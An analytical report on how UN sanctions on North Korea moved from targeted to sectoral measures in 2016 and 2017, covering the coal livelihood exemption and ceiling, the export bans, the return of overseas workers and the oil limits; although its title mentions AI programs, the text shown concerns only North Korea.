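# From targeted to sectoral UN sanctions on North Korea, 2016 to 2017, and the question of a similar path for dangerous AI programs

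## Targeted sanctions on North Korea, 2006 to 2015

The United Nations Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) since October 2006, when the country first tested a nuclear device. For almost ten years the sanctions covered weapons, the goods and money used to make them, luxury items, and a list of named people and firms. Between March 2016 and December 2017, as North Korea tested more nuclear devices and its first intercontinental missiles, the Council also banned most of the country's exports, limited the oil it could buy and ordered its overseas workers home. The National Committee on North Korea's *Sanctions Special Report* treats this "near-comprehensive" regime as a third phase, after the Cold War embargoes of the United States and some of its allies and the targeted UN measures that began in the 2000s.

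### How the Council binds states

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold a veto. Many of its resolutions are only recommendations, but under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace, it can make decisions that every UN member is legally required to carry out. Article 41, which appears in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, covers measures short of armed force, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" and the cutting of transport, postal, radio and diplomatic links, although it never uses the word "sanctions".

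The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. *The United Nations Sanctions Policy and International Law* describes this as a sort of monopoly over definitions, since the Security Council alone decides whether such a threat exists. In practice, the limit on this power is political, because a sanctions resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Measures against North Korea could therefore go only as far as China and Russia allowed. The UN also has no customs officers, so each government has to write the Council's decision into national law and police its own ports, banks and companies.

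Article 41 allows very different degrees of pressure. Targeted sanctions apply to named persons, firms or goods tied to the conduct the Council wants to stop. In 2009, a Council committee froze the assets of the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, North Korea's main arms dealer. Sectoral sanctions cover a whole branch of an economy, regardless of who is trading. The September 2017 ban on North Korean textiles applied to every garment factory in the country, including those with no link to the army. Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade and finance with a country. Iraq is the standard example.

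Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council cut off almost all Iraqi trade. It exempted medicine and, in "humanitarian circumstances", food. Iraq depended on oil exports and imported most of its food, but it could not legally sell oil to pay for food until a UN programme started in late 1996. In 1999 a UNICEF survey reported that deaths among children under five had more than doubled in the parts of Iraq that the government controlled. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Baghdad resigned in protest. Surveys after the 2003 war found no such rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 figures. Diplomats in the 1990s did not have these later findings, and the general complaint that the embargo had impoverished ordinary Iraqis while the government ran the rations and stayed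 in power did not rest on one survey. The Council has not started a comprehensive embargo since the one on Haiti in 1994. When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, targeted measures were the normal response.

### What the Council restricted, 2006 to 2013

The first resolution, 1718, came five days after the test of 9 October 2006. The Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII but ruled out automatic military enforcement (United Nations, 2006). The resolution barred states from supplying North Korea with heavy arms, nuclear technology and related training, and it imposed an asset freeze and travel ban on people connected with the nuclear program. It also banned sales of luxury goods, on the theory that this would affect only the elite. The Council did not define luxury goods, leaving each government to draw up its own list.

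Resolution 1718 also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, known as the 1718 Committee, to oversee the sanctions. It adds names to the sanctions list, keeps the lists of banned goods and decides on requests for exemptions. Because it works by consensus, any member can block a new name or an exemption.

A second nuclear test, in May 2009, led to resolution 1874. The Council extended the arms embargo to all weapons except small arms that North Korea bought from abroad, and called on states to inspect suspicious cargo and to refuse financial services that might support the weapons programs. It also created the Panel of Experts, made up of seven (later eight) specialists in fields such as missiles, customs and finance. The Panel examined seized cargo, traced parts to their makers and published what it found. It also asked governments to explain shipments, but it could not compel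 anyone to answer. A Russian veto ended its mandate in 2024.

The Council passed two more resolutions in early 2013. North Korea had put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 with a rocket that used ballistic missile technology, and the Council responded in resolution 2087 mostly by adding names to the sanctions list and warning about couriers carrying bulk cash. After North Korea's third nuclear test in February, resolution 2094 turned several of the earlier requests into duties. States now had to block money transfers, including cash, that could contribute to the weapons programs, and inspect cargo on their territory when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Council also gave its first examples of luxury goods (yachts, racing cars, certain jewellery) and told states to watch North Korean diplomats more closely.

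These sanctions did not ban ordinary trade. A Chinese steel mill could buy North Korean coal, and a Chinese clothing brand could have its coats sewn in Pyongyang, as long as the seller was not on the sanctions list and the money did not go to weapons, though buyers had little way to check where their money went.

### The economy on the eve of 2016

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so outsiders estimate its trade by adding up what its partners report. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, has done this for many years. 38 North's *North Korea's Foreign Trade* (2015) says KOTRA's figures deserve "at least a minimal degree of trust", which is a good rating for data on North Korean trade. KOTRA put total exports in 2015 at $2.7 billion. The Korea Development Institute, a South Korean state-run think tank, put them at $2.93 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Exports of mineral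 resources backs N. Korea's economy* (2016).

The breakdown below uses KOTRA's figures. The 2015 figures come from Customs Today's *N Korea's trade volume drops 18% in 2015*. The seafood figure is for 2014 and comes from North Korean Economy Watch's *North Korea's trade volume in 2014* (2015), a blog post that collects press reports.

| Export | Value | Share of that year's exports |
|---|---|---|
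| Coal and similar fuels (2015) | $1.08 billion | 40.2% |
| Clothing (2015) | $800 million | 29.7% |
| Fish and shellfish (2014) | $140 million | about 4% |

Mining and clothing together brought in about 70% of North Korea's export income. The dependence on mining was fairly new. Minerals made up 4.4% of exports in 1998 and 46.1% in 2015, according to the Korea Development Institute. Clothing exports also grew, by 23.7% in 2014 to $640 million, according to KOTRA figures reported by North Korean Economy Watch.

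Exports fell by about 15% in 2015, before the Council had restricted any of these sectors. The price of coal dropped by more than 20% that year and that of iron ore by about 31%, according to a South Korean institute's report summarised in North Korean Economy Watch's *DPRK – China Trade in 2015*. North Korea shipped more coal to China but earned less from it, according to North Korea in the World, a database on the country's foreign relations. Total trade peaked at $7.61 billion in 2014 and fell to $6.25 billion in 2015, so measuring the effect of sanctions from 2014 would attribute to them a slump that began in the commodity markets.

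By KOTRA's count, China accounted for 91.3% of this trade in 2015, up from 24.8% in 2000. The OECD's *Economic co-operation with North Korea* puts China's share for 2015 at only 64% because it includes trade with South Korea, which KOTRA leaves out. Most of that inter-Korean trade ran through the Kaesong industrial complex, just north of the border, where 124 South Korean factories employed 54,763 North Koreans in late 2015. According to 38 North, their wages brought in about $100 million a year. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test and another long-range rocket launch, Seoul shut the complex in February 2016, leaving China as almost the North's only customer.

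Oil imports are harder to measure. China was the only supplier of crude, and its customs service recorded exports of roughly half a million tonnes a year until 2013, then none in 2014. South Korean diplomats in Beijing cautioned against concluding much from this, because China had previously sent crude as aid without recording it. The 2015 estimates seem to support their caution. KOTRA's figure for trade with China is about $280 million higher than that of another South Korean institute, which excluded crude oil, and unrecorded crude is the most likely explanation for the gap. Refined fuels also came from China, with a little from Russia. *Russian trade with North Korea in 2015* (2016) reports that Russia's total exports to the country were only about $78 million that year, of which about 83% was mineral products, mainly fuel.

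North Korea also earned money from workers abroad, whose pay does not appear in trade figures. Marzuki Darusman, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in North Korea, reported in 2015 that more than 50,000 North Koreans were working in other countries, mainly China and Russia, and that they earned the state between $1.2 billion and $2.3 billion a year. The headcount is plausible, but the earnings are much less so, because they work out to between $24,000 and $46,000 per worker, while a worker at Kaesong brought in less than $2,000. Logging in Siberia and building work in the Gulf paid better than Kaesong, but probably not thirteen times better. Either there were far more than 50,000 workers or, more likely, the state earned well below the reported range.

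### Evidence that targeted measures were failing

By January 2016 North Korea had tested four nuclear devices, three of them under sanctions. The tests alone do not prove that the sanctions had no effect, since nobody can observe how the program would have developed without them. The rocket launched in December 2012 is more direct evidence that six years of bans on missile technology had not cut off foreign suppliers. CSIS's *Technology Based Sanctions and North Korea's Missile Program* reports that UN investigators found parts from at least six countries in the remains that the South Korean navy recovered from the sea.

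John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed defectors for three years. The defectors had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy for the regime and whose job includes evading sanctions. Park and Walsh presented their study in Washington in November 2016, and the Brookings Institution published the transcript as *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). Walsh made clear that they had studied only whether sanctions kept weapons technology and materials out of North Korean hands, not whether sanctions could coerce or punish a regime, bring it down or provide bargaining chips. They found that sanctions had not kept these goods out, and they thought sanctions had in some respects helped the trading companies.

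They describe a market mechanism. A new round of sanctions makes it riskier for a private Chinese company to deal with a North Korean client, so the company keeps the client but asks for a higher commission. Higher commissions then attract more capable middlemen who would not have taken the business before. These firms subcontract the shipping and financing to other Chinese firms. The North Koreans pay most of the bill on delivery, so little money moves early on that a bank or an investigator could notice.

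North Korean managers who once made day trips across the border had also moved into Chinese cities with their families and put their children in local schools. Many held diplomatic credentials, which let them stay for years and learn the market. They also worked through Hong Kong, where the volume of cargo gave them cover, and increasingly through Singapore's financial industry. This was a clear improvement on the old method, which Walsh recalled as rusty freighters hugging the coast.

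It is less clear how much sanctions contributed to the improvement in North Korea's procurement. Park dates the change to 2009, when the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao visited Pyongyang with a large delegation and signed agreements that signaled to Chinese businesses that it was safe to trade with the North. China was booming and foreign manufacturers were building plants there, so a North Korean buyer could find far more of what he wanted next door regardless of what the Security Council did. Former managers also know more about how deals got done than about how many fell through, and higher commissions still cost Pyongyang money. The finding that procurement survived the sanctions is solid, and the mechanism by which sanctions might have improved it is believable, but the interviews cannot separate that effect from the effect of China's growth.

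According to Park, new North Korean coal mines opened just as the coal price peaked, and the regime built up large balances inside China from the sales. It used some of that money for weapons-related purchases. Park stressed that the great majority of the trade was harmless, but he called the commercial channel itself a dual-use technology because it could carry harmful trade as well.

This suggests two different policies. One is to target the middlemen better. There were few North Korean agents, and Park pointed to work by the research group C4ADS and the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, which had mapped the agents' Chinese partners from commercially available data. The other policy is to restrict the legal trade that paid for the purchases and hid them. The Council had already begun to do this by the time Park and Walsh spoke in Washington, with a March 2016 ban on North Korean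 coal that exempted sales for people's livelihoods.

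## 2016: coal exports are exempted, then capped

The Council adopted resolution 2270 unanimously on 2 March 2016, eight weeks after North Korea's fourth nuclear test. American and Chinese diplomats led the drafting, and Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the text went further than any other sanctions regime in two decades. Its main new measures were the Council's first sectoral bans on North Korean exports, which covered minerals.

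### The bans in resolution 2270

The resolution's full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016). The Council banned exports of gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earth minerals outright. It also told states to stop supplying North Korea with aviation fuel, including kerosene used as rocket fuel. The 1718 Committee could approve deliveries for essential humanitarian needs, and foreign airports could still refuel a civilian airliner for the trip to North Korea and back. Every state now had to inspect all cargo going to or from the country, not only suspicious cargo.

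Coal was North Korea's big earner, bringing in just over $1 billion in 2015. The Council banned coal too, along with iron and iron ore, but with two exemptions. One protected Russian coal that reached China through the North Korean port of Rajin. A state buying this coal had to confirm from credible information that it came from outside North Korea and notify the Committee in advance. This exemption caused little trouble, and China later reported 53 such shipments in a year.

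The other, the livelihood exemption, covered sales of coal, iron and iron ore "determined to be exclusively for livelihood purposes" and unrelated to raising money for weapons.

### How the livelihood exemption worked

The exemption did not say who should determine whether a transaction qualified. It required no evidence or notice to the Committee, and it did not define "livelihood". Since each government enforces sanctions on its own companies, the decision fell to the country buying the coal. In practice that was China, which received more than 99% of North Korea's reported coal exports in 2016, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

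China's commerce ministry and customs service set out the procedure for claiming the exemption in Announcement No. 11, on 5 April 2016. A Chinese importer signed a "letter of commitment" stating that the purchase served people's livelihoods. The customs office then cleared the coal unless "solid information" confirmed that the trade did not serve livelihoods or had links to the nuclear or missile programs. The importer did not have to show where the money went. Any proof that a shipment did not qualify would have had to come from inside North Korea, where Chinese customs officers could not investigate.

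The Panel of Experts asked China how many importers had applied and whether they had to carry out any checks. China replied by restating the announcement. *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), the Panel's final report for the year, describes the exchange. Other governments had also told the Panel about coal from two companies with apparent military ties. One of them, Wonbong Trading Corporation, allegedly belonged to the network of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency already under UN sanctions. The other, Korea Kangbong Trading Corporation, had links to the armed forces ministry. China answered that neither company was on the UN sanctions list.

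That answer was accurate but missed the purpose of the new rule. The exemption did not cover any sale that raised money for weapons, even if the seller was not on a sanctions list. If Chinese officials only checked names against the list, the coal ban added very little to the existing targeted sanctions.

Resolution 2270 contains tighter clauses than the coal exemption. A state that wanted to lease a ship to North Korea for livelihood purposes had to notify the Committee beforehand, show that no North Korean would earn revenue from it, and explain how it would prevent violations. The revenue condition could not have applied to coal, which is sold to earn revenue, but the Council could easily have required advance notice. *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* (2017), a paper by the US Congressional Research Service, attributes the wording of the coal exemption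 to China's negotiators.

It was also unclear which goods the bans covered, because the Council named minerals but not the customs codes inspectors use to identify goods. China applied the iron ban only to pig iron, while Russia applied it to all iron and steel and to articles made from them. According to the Panel, a study by a North Korean university recommended getting around the bans by exporting fewer raw minerals and more processed products.

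### Chinese coal purchases under the exemption

China's imports of North Korean coal rose after the ban. The Congressional Research Service compared the eight months from April, when China issued its rules, through November. The average prices below are the dollar figures divided by the tonnage.

| April to November | Tons | Value | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.4 million | $759 million | $73 |
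| 2015 | 14.1 million | $726 million | $51 |
| 2016 | 15.0 million | $761 million | $51 |

The Panel, using nearly identical figures, concluded that the resolution had "no impact" on North Korea's revenue from coal and iron ore. This is a little too strong, because nobody knows what China would have bought without the ban. The value of China's purchases was 24% lower than a year earlier between April and July, then 47% higher between August and November. The early fall may reflect the market or hesitation by some importers, but any hesitation had ended by August.

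China bought 22.5 million tons of North Korean coal in 2016, worth $1.2 billion, according to William Brown's *Chinese Coal Imports from North Korea Surge in December, Despite Hard Sanctions*. When asked about the trade in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it "legal" and cited the livelihood exemption. *DPRK (North Korea)* (2017), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, describes the exemption as a way around the ban.

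The Congressional Research Service also suggests a broader reason, which is that Chinese officials doubted economic pressure would persuade North Korea to disarm and preferred negotiations. They may also have wanted to protect Chinese businesses and to avoid provoking the regime or causing its collapse. A government with those views had little reason to interpret a vague exemption strictly.

### The coal ceiling in resolution 2321

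North Korea tested a fifth nuclear device on 9 September 2016. The Council took until 30 November to respond with resolution 2321, which the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016) prints in full. The resolution banned exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc, with no livelihood exemption, and banned exports of statues unless the Committee approved the sale. Iron and iron ore kept their existing livelihood exemption.

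The Council capped the total amount of coal that all countries together could buy from North Korea. From 2017 the cap was $400,870,018 or 7.5 million tons a year, whichever was lower. For the last 32 days of 2016, it was $53,495,894 or 1,000,866 tons. Coal sold under the cap still had to serve livelihoods and could not involve anyone connected with the weapons programs. But the cap made these conditions matter much less, because North Korea could not legally earn more than about $401 million a year from its coal even if every letter of commitment was false.

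Dividing the dollar limit by the tonnage limit gives about $53.45 a ton for both periods. This is very close to the average price Chinese buyers paid in 2016, so the drafters probably chose a tonnage and multiplied it by a recent price. At about $53.45 a ton, sales would reach both limits at the same time. They would reach the tonnage limit first if the price were lower and the dollar limit first if it were higher, in which case the permitted tonnage would be $400,870,018 divided by the price.

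| Price per ton | Limit reached first | Tons allowed per year | Maximum revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Tonnage | 7.5 million | $300 million |
| $53.45 | Both together | 7.5 million | $401 million |
| $80 | Dollars | 5.0 million | $401 million |
| $91.87 | Dollars | 4.4 million | $401 million |

Once the coal price passed $53.45 a ton, a further rise therefore could not increase North Korea's earnings, because the country would have to sell fewer tons for the same money. A fall below that price would still reduce its earnings. With a tonnage limit alone, North Korea could have earned $600 million at $80 a ton.

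Because coal was already getting more expensive, the ceiling allowed fewer tons than its headline figure of 7.5 million. Chinese buyers paid about $73 a ton in November 2016, and the last price in the table is the Panel's estimate for December. Matthew Rycroft, the British ambassador to the UN, said the ceiling would deny North Korea a quarter of its foreign income. The Congressional Research Service similarly estimated that meeting the ceiling would have cut 2015 coal revenue by $649 million, more than 20% of that year's total exports.

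### Counting the coal

Enforcing the ceiling required a running count of purchases, which the livelihood exemption had never had. Each country buying North Korean coal had to report each month's tonnage to the Committee within 30 days of the month's end. The Panel had the same 30 days to estimate that month's average price from trade data. The Committee's secretary then multiplied the reported tonnage by the Panel's price and published the result on a UN website. The secretary had to notify all UN members when purchases reached 75%, 90% and 95% of the yearly ceiling, and at 95% members had to stop buying immediately.

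Using the Panel's price prevented a buyer and seller from staying under the dollar limit just by writing a low price on an invoice. But reporting was so slow that the order to stop could easily have come after purchases had exceeded the limit. At its December 2016 rate of buying, China would have used up the 2017 ceiling by about 6 March, while the January report was not due until 2 March and the February report until 30 March.

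In Announcement No. 81, issued on 23 December, China kept the letters of commitment and told importers to watch the UN website to avoid losses. That advice gave them a reason to buy early, before others used up the allowance.

### December 2016

China exceeded the first ceiling almost immediately. On 10 December its commerce ministry announced that China would not import North Korean coal from 11 December until the end of the month. Coal already in transit was exempt, according to Byrne (2016), in *Beijing bans North Korean coal for rest of December*. Yet the imports reported to the Committee for December totalled 2,001,634 tons. Katzeff Silberstein (2017), in *Causes for skepticism on China’s coal suspension*, quotes a news report that the UN website listed only one buyer, apparently China.

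The Panel covered the December coal again in its midterm report of September 2017, published like its final report as a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017). At the Panel's price of $91.87 a ton, the coal was worth $183.9 million. Its weight was twice the tonnage limit, and its value was 3.4 times the dollar limit. The dollar limit was the lower of the two at that price, allowing only about 582,000 tons. Chinese customs recorded a value of $168.2 million, which was still more than three times the dollar limit.

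China told the Panel by letter that the imports had happened before it took "concrete measures" to implement the resolution. This can only be part of the explanation, because Chinese ports would have had to handle about 200,000 tons a day, three times the November rate, to bring in 2 million tons before 11 December. More likely, ships already at sea kept unloading after the announcement, or customs offices cleared coal that had arrived earlier.

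Troy Stangarone wrote for the Korea Economic Institute that China may have exempted existing contracts from its suspension. He also thought Chinese diplomats had misjudged how much coal their country was about to import, partly because of a shortage at home. An analyst quoted by Business Recorder blamed looser restrictions on North Korean cargoes at some major Chinese ports. China could have exceeded the ceiling for any of these reasons without Beijing deliberately deciding to, but they show how little control the government had over the trade when it agreed to the limit.

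### China's suspension of coal imports in February 2017

Purchases continued at a slower pace in the new year. China reported 1.44 million tons for January and 1.23 million for February, which the Committee valued at a combined $231 million. On 18 February the Chinese government announced that it would suspend all imports of North Korean coal from the next day until the end of 2017.

The Congressional Research Service's *China's February 2017 Suspension of North Korean Coal Imports* (2017) gives several possible explanations for the suspension. North Korea had tested a ballistic missile on 12 February. The next day, assassins in Malaysia killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, reportedly with the nerve agent VX. China may have decided that these acts justified more pressure. China was also pushing for new talks, and it may have wanted goodwill from the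 new Trump administration, which was demanding that it do more. Or it may have wanted to avoid a second public embarrassment after the one in December.

The arithmetic fits the last explanation best. By the time of the suspension, China had used about 58% of the dollar limit for 2017. At the same pace it would have reached the limit in late March, so the suspension began only about five weeks before China would have had to stop buying. But the timing also fits the missile test and the killing, and China could have had more than one motive. The suspension did make China give up about $170 million of coal that it could still have bought from North Korea that year under the limit.

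North Korea's loss looks much smaller once December is included. From December to February, China bought $415 million of its coal, 91% of what the Council had allowed for December and all of 2017 combined. That left about $40 million unsold, and the Congressional Research Service estimates North Korea's net loss at perhaps $30 million. The resolution did not require China to count December's excess against the 2017 cap, but the result was almost the same as if it had.

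China largely kept to the suspension. According to Engineering News' *China's 2017 coal imports from Russia surge after N Korea ban*, Chinese customs figures for the rest of the year show North Korean coal only in August and September, around the time the Council replaced the ceiling with a full ban. Chinese buyers found other suppliers, and coal imports rose by 36% from Russia and 28% from Mongolia in 2017. North Korean sellers looked for other buyers, and the Panel traced shipments to Malaysia and Viet Nam, including one that went to Viet Nam after Thailand refused it. The only sale reported to the Committee for March was 6,342 tons to Malaysia, compared with the million or more tons a month that China had been importing, though unreported sales may have been larger.

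### Minerals with and without an exemption

The Panel's figures for other minerals give a rough idea of how much the exemption mattered. In December 2016 China imported about $15 million of copper, zinc and silver ore from North Korea, including refined copper and zinc. The Council had just banned these metals with no livelihood exemption. In January 2017 the total, including a little nickel, was about $250,000. China's imports of iron ore, which kept the exemption, rose from $5 million in December to $20 million in April 2017. The tonnage tripled, so higher prices were not the main cause. The Committee received no notifications of any of these imports.

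China's customs service could evidently stop a legal trade within weeks when the rule was clear. The comparison with coal is limited, because copper and zinc were worth far less to Chinese industry and customs data would not show smuggled metal.

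## 2017: export bans, oil limits and the return of workers

The Security Council's first new sanctions of 2017 followed the old pattern of targeting named people and organisations. After a run of missile tests in the spring, resolution 2356, adopted on 2 June, added 14 people and four organisations to the sanctions list but set no new limits on trade. One of the four was Kangbong Trading Corporation. China had previously answered questions about Kangbong's coal by pointing out that the company was not on the list, which was no longer true.

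The Council unanimously adopted three much broader resolutions before the end of the year. Resolution 2371, on 5 August, followed North Korea's first two launches of intercontinental missiles. Resolution 2375, on 11 September, followed its sixth nuclear test, and resolution 2397, on 22 December, followed another intercontinental launch.

### Export bans

In August the Council scrapped the eight-month-old coal ceiling and banned all North Korean coal, iron and iron ore. It dropped the livelihood exemption, so a Chinese importer could no longer clear a shipment by signing a letter of commitment. It also banned lead, lead ore and seafood. Foreign coal could still pass through the port of Rajin. Rathbone and Jeydel reprint the new text with a legal commentary in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*.

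The September ban on textiles covered everything from cloth to finished clothing, although the 1718 Committee could approve individual sales in advance. In December the Council banned exports of food and agricultural products, machinery, electrical equipment, earth and stone, wood, and vessels. It also clarified that the seafood ban covered fishing rights, which North Korea could otherwise have sold to foreign boats.

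The December list was more precise than the mineral bans of 2016, which had no customs codes. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* (2017) gives the international customs chapter for each banned group. The food ban was narrower than it sounds, because its three chapters mainly cover vegetables, fruit, nuts, oil seeds and medicinal plants, and exclude grain.

The table below shows what the Council banned in 2017 and how long buyers had to take delivery under existing contracts. The values for coal, iron, seafood and lead come from a US government fact sheet printed by The Washington Times (2017). Japan's ambassador gave the Council the textile figure, and the last figure comes from the US Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017).

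| Goods | Resolution | Estimated value per year | Time for existing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2371 | $401 million | None |
| Iron and iron ore | 2371 | $250 million | 30 days |
| Seafood | 2371 | $300 million | 30 days |
| Lead and lead ore | 2371 | $110 million | 30 days |
| Textiles | 2375 | $800 million | 90 days |
| Food, machinery, electrical equipment, earth and stone, wood, vessels | 2397 | $264 million | 30 days |

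The coal figure is the old ceiling, but North Korea had been earning more than that. China alone bought $1.2 billion of its coal in 2016. The difference probably explains two American claims that are otherwise hard to reconcile. In August the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the Council that North Korea would lose one-third of its exports, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *8019th meeting* (2017). Five weeks later she said that 90% of exports were under a full ban, according to the United Nations account of the September debate. But the textile ban had added only $800 million, about 27% of exports worth roughly $3 billion. If coal is counted at its 2016 value, the August bans cover about 62% of exports and the two resolutions together cover 89%. Haley seems to have counted coal at the ceiling in August and at its full value in September.

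Adding the December goods brings the total to about 97%. This is probably a little too high, because North Korea could still legally export goods outside the named groups, such as wigs, and had been selling metals that the Council banned in 2016. The seafood estimate looks especially high, at about twice KOTRA's figure for 2014.

To use the grace periods, a buyer needed a written contract finalised before the Council voted. The importing country also had to report the shipments to the Committee, within 45 days of the vote for most goods and 135 days for textiles. At $800 million a year, the extra 90 days of textile sales were worth about $200 million to North Korea. Clothing brands order months ahead, so an immediate ban would have left Chinese companies with unfinished orders in North Korean factories. Rathbone and Jeydel also point out that textiles were a more important source of jobs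 for North Koreans than the minerals targeted in earlier rounds.

### Workers and joint ventures

The limits on overseas workers became stricter with each resolution. In August the Council froze the number of work permits for North Koreans in each country at its current level. In September it banned new permits unless the Committee approved them, but exempted existing contracts. In December it ordered every country to send home all North Koreans earning income there, along with their government minders. Countries had to do this "immediately but no later than 24 months" after the vote, which made the deadline 22 December 2019.

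A US official estimated in September that about 93,000 North Koreans were working abroad and that the permit ban would eventually cost the state about $500 million a year, according to an Associated Press story in the Concord Monitor. By December the US Mission to the United Nations was using similar figures, with about 50,000 of the workers in China and 30,000 in Russia. These estimates work out to a little over $5,000 per worker a year, which is much more believable than the $24,000 or more implied by the UN rapporteur's 2015 estimate.

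The order to send workers home applied to anyone with North Korean nationality who earned income abroad, whether or not the money went to the government. It exempted people who were also citizens of the host country and people whom the host country could not send back under national or international law, including refugee and human rights law. It also left the legal protections of diplomats and UN staff in place. The US Mission described the exceptions as protecting defectors, refugees, asylum seekers and trafficking victims who would face persecution at home.

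But the host government decided who qualified. About half the workers were in China, which treats North Koreans who cross the border without permission as illegal economic migrants, not refugees. So a worker there who was afraid to go home had little reason to rely on the exception.

The December order was also in tension with one of the reasons given for acting. In August the British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, had called overseas labour a form of modern slavery and promised to work towards ending it. The order did end it, but by returning the workers to the government that had sent them. Bolivia voted in favour but objected to the "disregard for their human rights", in the words of the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017).

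The Council treated foreign investment in much the same way as labour. In August it banned new joint ventures with North Koreans and new investment in existing ones. In September it told states to close existing ventures within 120 days unless the Committee approved them. Haley argued that this would keep foreign technology and knowledge from the weapons program, but the ban covered restaurants as well as electronics plants. The Council exempted existing hydroelectric projects between China and North Korea, and the Russian railway and port project at Rajin, provided the project exported only Russian coal. It also signalled that the Committee might approve public utilities that did not make a profit.

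### How 12 months became 24

Lee (2017), a journalist who covers the UN for Inner City Press, obtained the final draft of resolution 2397 on the day of the vote. It gave countries 12 months to send workers home. The vote was due at one o'clock, but Haley and the Russian and Chinese envoys left the room, and the meeting started half an hour late. When they returned, the Council adopted a text with a 24-month deadline.

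Russia had asked for the change. Its deputy ambassador, Vladimir Safronkov, told the Council that two years was the minimum Russia could accept because of the "logistics aspects of the problem", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He also complained that the drafters had changed wording a minute before the vote.

Russia's stated reason is plausible, because it had about 30,000 workers to replace and transport, many of them on building sites and in logging camps. The longer deadline also let Russian employers keep cheap labour and North Korea keep collecting the money. The United States estimated that money at $500 million a year, so the extra 12 months could have been worth up to that much if every worker stayed until the deadline.

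The Council tried to discourage governments from leaving the returns to the last month. Each country had to report after 15 months on how many workers it had sent home in the first year, and to explain why if it was less than half. The resolution set no penalty for falling short of half. A final report was due after 27 months.

### Limits on oil

Before September 2017, the Council had limited sales of aviation fuel but not of ordinary fuel. Resolution 2375 banned sales of condensates and natural gas liquids, light fuels that North Korea might have used in place of petrol and diesel. It capped sales of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year from 2018. Each country could sell North Korea no more crude oil than it had sold in the previous 12 months.

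Ten days before the 2-million-barrel limit was due to take effect, the Council cut it to 500,000 barrels a year in resolution 2397. It also replaced the crude rule with a limit of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year across all suppliers. The old crude rule had been nearly impossible to check because China, the main supplier, did not publish its sales. The new one required suppliers to report to the Committee every 90 days.

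The limit on crude did not require a cut. Four million barrels was the US estimate of what North Korea already imported, and 525,000 tons is close to the roughly 500,000 tons a year that Chinese customs recorded until 2013. The two figures do not quite match, because crude typically runs to about 7.3 barrels a ton, which would make 4 million barrels nearly 550,000 tons. The Council had specified that the lower of two limits applied to coal, but it did not do so for crude.

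The cut to refined fuel was much deeper. Fortune (2017) quotes a US official's estimate that North Korea imported about 4.5 million barrels a year. From that level, a limit of 2 million barrels is a cut of 56%, and a limit of 500,000 is a cut of 89%:

(4.5 million − 0.5 million) ÷ 4.5 million = 0.89

A barrel holds 159 litres, so 500,000 barrels is 79.5 million litres. North Korea has about 25 million people, so that is 3.2 litres per person a year, or less than two teaspoons a day.

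The 89% figure overstates the loss of oil because it leaves out crude, which North Korea refines into petrol, diesel and heavier fuels. The table below includes both crude and refined products, starting from the US estimates for 2016.

| | 2016 | Annual limit in resolution 2375 | Resolution 2397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined fuel, barrels | 4.5 million | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Refined fuel, litres per person | 29 | 13 | 3 |
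| Crude oil, barrels | 4 million | about 4 million | 4 million |
| Crude oil, litres per person | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All oil, barrels | 8.5 million | 6 million | 4.5 million |
| Cut in all oil from 2016 | | 29% | 47% |

North Korea could therefore still legally import just over half as much oil as before. Only part of a barrel of crude becomes petrol or diesel, so the loss of usable motor fuel would have been somewhat greater than 47%. The average per person also doesn't show how the state divides fuel among the army, farms and everyone else.

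The baseline is the weakest number here. BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) explains that outsiders had struggled to estimate North Korea's oil use before the September vote because trade data were so poor. A cut to 500,000 barrels of refined fuel a year would be 83% if the country had been importing 3 million barrels, and 92% if it had been importing 6 million. The reduction is severe either way, but the 89% in American statements rests on an estimate that nobody outside the US government could check.

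### Counting the fuel

The Council reused the counting system it had designed for coal, with reports every 30 days and warnings to all UN members at 75%, 90% and 95% of the yearly limit. It added a requirement that sellers' governments identify everyone involved in each transaction. The yearly limit for refined fuel was 500,000 barrels, so the warnings came at 375,000, 450,000 and 475,000. Because sales had to stop at 95%, the real limit was closer to 475,000 barrels than to 500,000 if suppliers followed the rules exactly.

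Fuel was simpler to count than coal because its limit had no dollar amount, so the Panel of Experts did not have to estimate a price. But if suppliers sold fuel at a steady pace, they would reach 95% of the limit in mid-December, and the reports showing this might arrive too late, in January. The limit was also in barrels, while customs services usually record fuel by weight, and the resolution gave no conversion rate. Half a million barrels is roughly 59,000 tons of petrol or 67,000 tons of diesel.

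A more serious weakness was that the count included only sales that governments reported, and smugglers who transferred fuel between ships at sea had no reason to report their sales. The Council already knew about this trade and mentioned it in the resolution.

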